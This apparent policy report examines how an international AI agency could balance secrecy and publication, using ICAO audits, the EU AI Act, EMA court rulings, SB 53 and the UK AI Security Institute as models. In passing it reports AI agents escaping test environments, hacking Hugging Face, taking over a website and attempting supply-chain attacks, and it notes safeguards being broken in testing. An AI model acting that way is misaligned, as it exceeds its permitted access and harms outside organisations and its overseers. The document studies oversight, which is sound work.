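Since 2006 ICAO has separately handled urgent dangers, which it calls significant safety concerns. One arises when, for example, a government has certified an airline that does not meet minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. The auditors tell the government before they leave, and ICAO sends a formal notice within fifteen days. If the government does not fix the problem in the time allowed, ICAO tells all other governments. In 2012 the Council decided to inform the public too, and the Assembly endorsed the decision the following year. ICAO (2013) told the Assembly that a new concern would appear on the public website 90 days after governments saw it, in standard wording and with room for the state's reply. Publication began in January 2014, according to ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*.

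ICAO treats its separate audits of aviation security differently. *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* notes only that states may choose to disclose their own results. This caution is justified because a list of gaps in an airport's screening is dangerous to publish.

### Did publicity speed up repairs?

The largest recorded improvement came before the public could see the results. Blumenkron reports that 152 states fell short on 29.3% of the requirements in their first audits and 13.3% at the follow-up visits, which were complete by 2004. At that time other governments could see summaries, and the public could see whatever a state chose to release. Compulsory audits, return visits, technical help and pressure from other governments must account for most of the change.

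The record on significant safety concerns is similar. ICAO had identified 43 by July 2013, and governments had resolved 26 before any public notice existed. They fixed seven within fifteen days, before other governments learned of them. This is some evidence for giving governments a warning and a short deadline before disclosure, because a government that acts quickly can avoid exposure altogether.

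Twelve states still had unresolved concerns in July 2013. Eight did in 2015, according to ICAO, and by 2019 only three individual concerns were left. Public notices may have contributed to this decline, but ICAO was also sending experts and arranging outside help for the same countries. Haiti's case shows the limits of publicity. In December 2012, ICAO found a problem with how Haiti certified airlines. ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019) announced that the problem was resolved, about five years after the notice became public.

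Thailand moved faster, receiving a public notice in 2015 and clearing it in October 2017, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). In between, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which limited Thai airlines' flights there, and British advisers spent more than a year helping the Thai regulator. The commercial penalty probably mattered more than embarrassment, and the American authorities could have read about the problem on ICAO's secure website without the public notice.

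Blumenkron makes the strongest case for openness with a different set of figures. In 2006 ICAO gave the regulators' conference a list of 26 states that it had been unable to audit or revisit, or that had not submitted a plan to correct their problems. By July 2008 only nine remained on the list. The drop followed both the new procedure for reporting violators and the decision to publish. However, some of the 26 had been too dangerous to visit, and others asked for assistance and got it.

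There is much less evidence on candour. Several governments, including those of Britain, Australia and Sweden, had released full summaries of their earlier audits but released only the chart in the next round. Governments seem to have grown more careful once publication was routine, though the two choices are not quite comparable because the new reports were longer and covered more subjects. This affected what the public read, but not necessarily what the auditors learned. ICAO's auditors visit in person and work through standard questions, so they depend less than the WHO does on governments volunteering bad news.

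Governments also feared that others would misuse the results. The Assembly had said that states should use them only for safety, and Blumenkron repeats allegations that American ratings of foreign regulators sometimes served commercial or political ends. Outside researchers could check these allegations only because the review figures were published. The United States rated Uruguay as failing in 2008, when Uruguay had fallen short on 8% of requirements in ICAO's last review. Brazil (10%), China (11%) and Portugal (17%) had fallen short on more but had never received a failing American rating. The comparison is rough because the reviews were several years old by then.

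### What each rule would require of an AI agency

Suppose a government tells the agency about the virus-writing model before its release. Under a copy of Article 11, the report would stay with the agency as long as the model was secure and the developer could control it. If thieves then copied the model to another country, the agency could tell other governments, but it could not tell hospitals or companies that make DNA to order unless the news was already public. An AI agency should drop the requirement that the news already be public, because the people who most need the warning may be outside government.

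A rule with listed conditions also needs someone who can quickly establish that a condition is met. The WHO often has to ask the government with the most to lose from disclosure. An AI agency would need its own access to the model and staff who could run a test within days. It would also need a time limit on consultation, perhaps the 48 hours that the WHO's Director-General allows for disagreement about an emergency. The conditions should depend on things that inspectors can measure, such as how much the model helps a novice with a dangerous task and whether the developer has fixed the fault by a set date, because a condition like "unlikely to succeed" is too open to dispute during a crisis.

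ICAO's approach requires more preparation but less judgment at the time of disclosure. Governments would have to agree to publication in advance and on identical terms, since a developer or state that has just received a bad result has a strong reason to refuse. The agency would need standard tests, so that scores meant the same thing everywhere, and a fixed format that protected secrets without having to negotiate each report. It would also have to set a minimum level of detail, because ICAO let states choose how much to publish and most chose the chart.

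The closest parallel is an audit of governments, in which an AI agency could check whether each state has a law on training runs, inspectors who understand them and the power to stop one. Publishing the results would not reveal any company's training method, but it would help a developer planning a secret project find where the authorities were least likely to notice. The agency might therefore share the most serious gaps with governments before the public, as ICAO does.

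Publishing scores for individual developers would be riskier. A low score for protection against theft would make a developer a more attractive target for thieves. ICAO's 90-day delay before public notice would help if the fault were in a safeguard on a model that the company runs on its own computers, because the company could repair it in that time. If anyone can download the model, the company cannot repair the copies people already have. The agency would then have to use the delay to warn hospitals and DNA companies, and 90 days may be too long to wait before warning everyone else.

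## European Union law on AI companies' information

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding cross-border AI regime because it applies directly to companies in 27 countries, whereas the UN agencies make rules for governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks) through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. EU law also lets members of the public request files from the Commission and challenge a refusal in court, which none of the UN agencies allows.

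### Article 78 of the AI Act

The Act's confidentiality duty, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, applies to the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. It covers the Commission as an institution, whereas the secrecy clause in the IAEA's Statute does not cover the IAEA's Board.

The article protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Officials may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the risk of theft, but a file could be gone before a researcher asks for it.

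Article 78 has several exceptions:

- Its protection of trade secrets does not extend to cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. These include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest.
- The duty does not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. This preserves powers found elsewhere in the law and does not create a new one.
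- The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an agreement that protects it adequately.

A national authority that receives confidential information from another about AI used by police or border guards must consult the supplying authority before disclosing it, if disclosure would endanger security. This rule is weaker than originator control, because the supplying authority can object to the disclosure but cannot block it.

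Article 78 also requires officials to protect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". That law includes the public's right of access to documents, so Article 78 alone does not determine whether the Commission must release a file.

### What companies report and what they publish

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that has not signed is not bound by the code's rules on publication, but must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

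Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out three main kinds of report.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (how the company manages risk) | The full text, within five business days of its approval | A summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
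| Model Report (one model's risks, tests and safeguards) | The full text, normally by the model's release | A summary on the same condition, with the main results and safeguards in general terms |
| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident | Nothing |

The Model Report contains much of what an international inspector would want. It describes the training method in general terms and gives all the test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also report developments that change the wider risk, such as a new architecture that uses computation much more efficiently. The developer in the earlier example whose method cut training costs tenfold would therefore probably have to report it to the AI Office.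 The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The company normally sends an updated version at least every six months for its most capable models.

The public version is much weaker. The company may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information". It need not publish a summary if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The company makes these judgments first, and the code does not require it to mark what it has removed or explain why. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but outsiders cannot. If an outside evaluator tested the model, the company must include any available report from that evaluator, but only as far as the existing confidentiality terms negotiated between them allow.

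Article 53 of the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, whether or not the developer has signed the code. According to Margoni and King's *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026), these rules tend to limit more sensitive information to narrower audiences, under a duty of confidentiality.

A Model Report must describe how the company uses a model to develop or oversee other models. Companies' public statements can contain much less detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI disclosed that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. An outsider cannot learn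 from either statement how much the model did without supervision. Companies sometimes volunteer more. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed test results for it, including a large gain in hacking ability.

Charnock and colleagues would give the public only general summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted third parties. One of their reasons is that if a company revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. For some facts they suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, much as ICAO does with urgent safety concerns.

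### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the higher figure applies and that the Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The threat of a fine for such an answer partly fills the gap in Carnegie and Carson's theory, which does not explain why a company would supply evidence against itself.

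On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 developers. By then the office also had a serious test case, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

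Two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September, and the Commission's answers to journalists show how it handles incident reports. After agents took over a German website, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). Cornelißen found that he would not say when it had arrived. The code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so without the date, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. In the other case, an attack on the software library RubyGems, a spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI had filed no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Commission was evidently willing to say whether a report existed, even when the answer embarrassed the company. A filing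 date is hardly an industrial secret, so the Commission could probably have released that too.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told an audience in Dublin that the AI Office had sent companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

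By December a Commission spokesperson had named OpenAI and Anthropic and said officials were assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers models that escape during testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents. If they don't have to, the AI Office would have no file on those incidents for anyone to request.

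### Requesting a file

Suppose a virologist in Lyon asks the AI Office for the Model Report on the virus-writing model from the opening example. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including those received from outsiders. She doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, she can ask it to reconsider, and then sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

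The Commission must consult the company unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. The company can object, but the Commission decides. Governments have more control over formally classified documents they supply, because Article 9 of the regulation allows the release of such documents only with the originator's consent. If the report drew on a classified document from a French intelligence service, France could keep that document secret, but the company has no equivalent right over its own submission.

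Article 4 lists the grounds for refusal. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or a person's privacy, however useful the information would be to the public. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection or investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". If only part of a document qualifies for protection, the Commission must release the rest.

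The person requesting the document must show why the public interest is strong enough, and the EU courts do not accept a general appeal to openness. The virologist would need to show that disclosure is necessary in this case, for example because laboratories cannot adjust their screening without knowing which kind of virus the model helps with. That argument supports releasing the type of virus but not the training method, which laboratories do not need.

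EU environmental law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing documents that concern emissions into the environment, so commercial interests cannot prevent their release. In 2019 the General Court relied on this rule when it overturned the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release parts of studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. The AI Act contains no such presumption, even for a finding that a model could help cause mass deaths.

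### The 2020 medicines rulings

The most useful precedents come from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which, like the AI Office, holds long technical reports that companies have to submit. In 2015 a drug company asked the EMA for a clinical study report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA agreed to release most of the report, redacting batch numbers, details of laboratory methods, discussions with the American regulator about the study's design, and dates that might identify patients. PTC sued to keep the whole report confidential. In a parallel case, MSD Animal Health and a related company tried to block the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

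Both cases reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled for the EMA on 22 January 2020. The companies wanted the court to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole, and its adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, agreed with them. The judges instead held that an EU body may sometimes rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but does not have to, and that the EMA was entitled to examine the reports piece by piece.

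A company that wants to block release therefore has to do several things:

- It must identify the passages that need protection. Calling the whole document confidential is not enough.
- It must explain what each passage contains and how its release would specifically and actually harm the company's commercial interests.
- It must show that the harm is reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.
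- It must explain this to the agency while the agency is considering the request, because the court judges the agency's decision on what the agency knew at the time.

PTC and MSD failed because their objections were too general. The companies had not shown that the commercial exception applied to the disputed passages, so the courts never had to consider whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

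This test helps separate real secrets from excuses, which the European Union could not do in the shipbuilding dispute. The official who decides has read the document and can check each objection against its text. The AI company in the opening example could probably satisfy the test for its training method by explaining that competitors do not know the method and could copy it. The company would find it much harder to justify withholding the finding that the model can guide a novice, because the harm to its sales would come from what the model does, not from a competitor using its secret.

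However, the rulings show that the law has two weaknesses for the public. First, a rival company can request a document as easily as a virologist can, and in practice the Commission will have to give everyone whatever it must give one applicant. It therefore cannot use this law to release a sensitive passage to hospitals alone. Second, litigation is slow. The EMA decided to release the reports in late 2015, but the General Court suspended the release while the companies pursued their cases. The companies lost, but the reports stayed confidential for more than four years. The virus-writing model would be obsolete after a delay that long.

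### Would the AI Office follow the medicines agency?

The court allowed the EMA to release reports but did not require other bodies to do the same. The EMA already had a policy of releasing them once it had decided whether to license a drug. The AI Office works under Article 78, and the Commission could argue that companies would stop cooperating if their reports became public. The courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for several kinds of Commission file, including those on cartels and mergers. If they accepted one for AI files, the Commission could refuse a request without examining each passage. The virologist would then have to show that the presumption did not apply to her document or that the public interest outweighed it.

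The presumption would be easiest to defend for the files on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission is still assessing the companies' replies and may soon open formal proceedings, so it can also cite the exception for investigations. A routine Model Report on a model already on sale more closely resembles a clinical report on a licensed drug, though the comparison is not exact because a licensing decision has a clear end, while the AI Office supervises a model for as long as the company sells it.

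If the AI Office did go through the virologist's document piece by piece, the likely result would be something like this.

| Part of the Model Report | Likely decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The finding that the model can guide a novice | Release | The company would struggle to show a specific commercial harm |
| The general type of virus | Uncertain | It could help both laboratories and attackers |
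| The questions that produced the instructions | Refuse | Public security, which the public interest cannot override |
| The comparison that reveals the training method | Refuse | Competitors could copy the method, and laboratories do not need it |
| Employees' names | Refuse | Privacy |

The virologist would get the warning but not the best evidence for it. Unlike someone reading an OPCW summary, she could ask a court to check whether the Commission had justified each redaction. An international AI agency could offer the same protection only if its treaty created a tribunal that could read the full file and rule within weeks.

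### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to disclose more to the public than the EU code does in some respects, but less to the government. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, whereas the EU code requires them to publish a summary only if "necessary". They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe in the published version what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. The EU code could adopt this rule with little added burden. Because the largest American developers sell in both places, European readers may already learn more from a framework written for California.

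Developers send California reports of serious incidents and, as Charnock and colleagues note, quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the virologist's counterpart in San Diego could not obtain them through a public records request. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on incidents that combines the information and omits the companies' names. A reader who remembered the news about Hugging Face would still easily recognise OpenAI in an anonymous account of the attack.

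*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The report credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit. An auditor who can read a company's unredacted records could tell the public whether its published claims are accurate without releasing the records. The public would still have to trust the auditor, so it would matter who chose and paid the auditor and whether the company could edit the published conclusions.

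## International AI bodies that exist today

The European AI Office can demand an AI company's records, but no international body can yet do so. Government testing institutes, which cooperate through an international network, test models that companies give them access to. The Hiroshima reporting framework, a project of the G7 group of large democracies, publishes companies' reports about themselves. Two scientific panels summarise research that is already public.

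| Body | What it can see | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Models that companies lend them, sometimes before release, and models that anyone can download | Some reports on named models, combined results, testing methods |
| The institutes' network | Whatever its members choose to share | Guidance on testing, reports on joint exercises |
| Hiroshima framework | Companies' written answers to 39 questions | The answers |
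| Scientific panels | Published research | Their full assessments |

### What the UK institute sees and publishes

Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading companies have since volunteered their models for testing. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the usual arrangement in its appendix. The model stays on the company's computers, and the institute's staff send it questions and read the answers. Sometimes they test a version with different safeguards from the public one. They often cannot fine-tune the model, that is, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

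With this access, the institute could find that a model guides a novice through making a virus, but it would probably not learn which training method produced the ability. It therefore has fewer industrial secrets to protect than MIRI's proposed agency would, but also less evidence to rebut a company that calls the result a fluke. An embedded assessment, which gives outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company, can reveal more.

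For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, though it published a few evaluations of named models in 2024. It then decided that the public needed data to cope with the speed of AI development. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute also uses its findings when working with national security partners and foreign counterparts.

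The Trends Report combines results from tests of more than 30 models. It names no model or company, and it leaves out the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse. In one test, very close to the opening example, the institute asked people without expertise to write instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for obtaining live virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people who used leading AI models as for people who had only the internet.

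The AI Security Institute could therefore warn the public about this ability without exposing a training method or giving attackers the test questions. But readers could not tell which models had helped most, so no company had to answer for the result. The findings on safeguards have the same problem. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. A hospital or bank choosing between them would want to know which was harder to break.

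In 2026 the AI Security Institute published more about named models. In April it reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that Anthropic's model was better at hacking than earlier models. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute can evidently publish unfavourable findings about companies that give it access to their models voluntarily.

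The AI Security Institute does not need anyone's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 it reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who dislikes the findings cannot stop the institute from testing its next model if that model is also released openly.

The institute also disclosed its own failure. During a routine hacking test, AI agents under its supervision took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later published an analysis of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. An international agency would need a rule for incidents like this, because the wish to avoid embarrassment would give it a reason for secrecy unrelated to company secrets or public safety.

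Outsiders do not know which evaluations the institute has kept private, and this is the main weakness in its record. A model with no published report may have passed, failed or never been submitted to the institute. The agency in MIRI's draft could avoid this ambiguity by publishing a list of the models it had tested, even when it withheld the results.

### What an average gives away

Aggregating results hides little when only a few companies are involved. Suppose an agency tests models from three companies on how much they help a novice with dangerous biology, on a scale from 0 to 100. Company A's model scores 50, B's scores 60 and C's scores 70. The agency publishes only the average, 60.

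Anyone who knows there were three companies can multiply 60 by 3 to get a total of 180. Each company can then subtract its own score.

| Who is calculating | Calculation | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 − 50 = 130 | B and C average 65, and neither scored below 30 |
| B | 180 − 60 = 120 | A and C average 60, and neither scored below 20 |
| C | 180 − 70 = 110 | A and B average 55, and neither scored below 10 |
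| A and B together | 180 − 50 − 60 = 70 | C scored exactly 70 |

A company acting alone learns whether it is above or below the average of its rivals, which is commercially useful but does not reveal either rival's score. Two companies that share their scores with each other can work out the third company's score exactly, and so can any journalist if both companies advertise their scores.

If *n* companies have an average score of *m*, someone who knows *k* of the scores can subtract them from *nm* to get the total for the other *n* − *k*. When *k* is *n* − 1, that total is the last company's score. This requires knowing two scores if there are three companies and twenty-nine if there are thirty. If thirty companies averaged 60, company A could work out only that the other twenty-nine averaged about 60.3.

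Regular updates reveal more. If the average rises from 60 to 65 next quarter, and C is the only company with a new model, an outsider who knows none of the individual scores can infer that C's rose by 15 points. Rounding helps somewhat. If the agency rounded to the nearest ten, the published 60 could mean any average from 55 to 65, so A and B together could place C's score only between 55 and 85. But the public might miss a real rise from 56 to 64.

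An average can also hide what the public most needs to know. Scores of 60, 60 and 60 have the same average as scores of 20, 60 and 100, but the second set includes a far more dangerous model. Many charts in the Trends Report avoid this by showing the best result so far, but they also place models by release date. Companies announce their releases, so a reader could probably use the dates to identify several of the record-setting models.

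### Sharing among the institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024. According to the institute, the other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. China is not a member. In 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

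The new name suits the network's publications, which are mostly about how to test models. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* covers exercises on testing models in different languages and testing AI agents. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Outside evaluators can use this guidance, but readers can't learn from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

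A March 2025 proposal, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), helps explain why the network keeps to such material. It considers what the British and American institutes, which had the best access because the leading companies were in their countries, should tell the other institutes. Thurnherr sorts information that would be useful to share into three tiers, based on whether it might contain proprietary information and whether a leak could advance rivals' AI or harm national security.

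| Tier | Examples | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole network |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results once the model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, training secrets | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

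Under this scheme, the finding that a model can guide a novice would be high-trust information until the company released the model, and would then move into the gray area. Most of the network might therefore learn of the danger only after the public could use the model, too late for a government that wanted its DNA companies to tighten their screening beforehand. If the company used the model only internally, or if thieves took it before release, the finding would remain high-trust information.

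Thurnherr is cautious because companies cooperate voluntarily. A company that saw its results reach a competitor's government could stop sharing with its own country's institute, and then nobody in the network would have them. This is a good reason for the present arrangement as long as the institutes' legal powers are weak. Thurnherr accepts that keeping companies cooperative may matter less if the institutes gain the power to compel disclosure. A treaty agency with inspection rights could share more, though it would still need to guard against leaks.

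Better security might also justify moving some material to a lower tier. Thurnherr thinks the network "in its current state" is a poor place for detailed reports of attacks on AI companies. Carnegie and Carson would probably see this as a reason to build a confidentiality system before asking members to share more.

Thurnherr also warns that sharing can make research too uniform. If every institute adopts the same test, a flaw in it will mislead them all. This is a reason for an AI agency to let some evaluators repeat its work with their own methods.

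### The model that Britain did not test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models, for approved partners only and with looser safeguards than its public models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had not submitted the model to the UK institute but had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release.

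On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the American government to widen access.

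The American reason was serious, because a model that is unusually good at hacking can find faults in government networks, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of theft. But Britain has networks to protect too, and its institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release. If the model could find faults in software that both countries used, delaying the British tests left Britain less time to prepare.

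The White House soon reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the institute would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

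Rules on publication could not have fixed the weakness in this episode, because the British institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 and so had no test results to publish or withhold. An international agency that relied on voluntary access would face the same risk whenever a company's home government objected. MIRI's September draft would reduce the risk by requiring copies of models from monitored training runs, but the agency would still need the home government to comply.

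### The unpublished American framework

The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviews models through voluntary agreements with developers, like its British counterpart, as the Miami Herald reported in May 2026. In June, President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. They finished it by the start of August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only the participating companies would get the details, so other companies, researchers and American allies would have to guess how the process worked.

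On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" but insists that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure, and how it operates. The signatories argued that secrecy would give the largest companies, which know what the government expects, an advantage over small and open-source developers. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing its own rules. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller companies had mostly been left out of the talks.

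The campaign group Protect Democracy had already sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced. The group asked for the text of the framework, the identities of the "trusted partners" who take part, and the legal authority for the process. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index of these records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.

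The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within the government. It did not cite the exemption for trade secrets, which suggests that the refusal has little to do with any company's training methods. The claim of privilege is also hard to reconcile with the meetings where officials reviewed the framework with industry, though a court might accept one of the other grounds.

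The government has arguments for keeping some of the framework secret. A developer could use a description of particular tests to train a model to pass them, and a hacker could use a list of weaknesses in federal systems. But neither argument would justify hiding who runs the process, how long a review takes or whether officials can delay a release. An international agency could publish facts like these about its own procedures without revealing anything it had learned from a company. MIRI's treaty should require this, because outsiders cannot judge a review finding without knowing the rules behind it.

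American law at least forced the government to produce the index. From it the public learned how many documents existed, how long the framework was and which legal grounds the government relied on. An agency could issue a similar list whenever it withheld its findings, and a tribunal could then examine each refusal.

### Companies' own accounts in the Hiroshima framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima process at their 2023 summit in Japan and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that December. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the code. They answer 39 questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects and publishes the reports.

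*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, covers the first round of reporting. It draws on all 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people, and interviews with officials, campaigners and companies. Japanese organisations submitted nine of the reports and American ones seven. Germany and Canada accounted for two apiece, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark for a single report each. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy had taken part, although all three belong to the G7. Chinese developers were ineligible because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's AI principles.

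Eighteen of the participants were large organisations, but three had fewer than ten employees. The participants included telecommunications operators and consultancies as well as developers of large models. The framework uses open-ended questions and sets no page limit to suit such a mixed group. Bogen and colleagues think this encouraged participation but made the reports hard to compare.

The reports run from 9 pages to 60. Thirteen describe practices across the whole organisation, ten mix these with details of particular models, and one concentrates on models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's model. If one company gives a paragraph on security testing and another gives five pages, a reader cannot tell whether the first does less testing or just describes it in less detail. Standard questions with required figures would help, but some participants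 may resist. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations, they heard objections to a proposed system for scoring or ranking the reports.

The framework also depends on companies describing themselves accurately. Bogen and colleagues say that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risks thoroughly, and they recommend stronger verification. They still see some value in the reports. Customers and researchers can learn which risks a company takes seriously, companies can copy good practices, and a small firm may improve its procedures because it has to write them down.

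Verification alone would not produce review findings, because the questions are mainly about a company's practices. The developer of the virus-writing model could truthfully say that it tests every model for biological risks, and an auditor could confirm this, but neither would have to tell the public what the latest test found. The framework avoids the conflict over confidentiality largely by letting companies leave out the sensitive facts.

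### The scientific panels

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chair the panel. The General Assembly asked the panel to analyse existing research and gave it no power to demand companies' files. The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July.

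The panel had full editorial control over the report. Because it worked from existing research, it did not need a company's permission to publish, and readers can look up its references. Like the Salisbury report, which Russia could check, an assessment that both American and Chinese scientists support is hard to dismiss as one country's propaganda. However, the agreement is only broad, and according to the disclaimer, members need not endorse every point.

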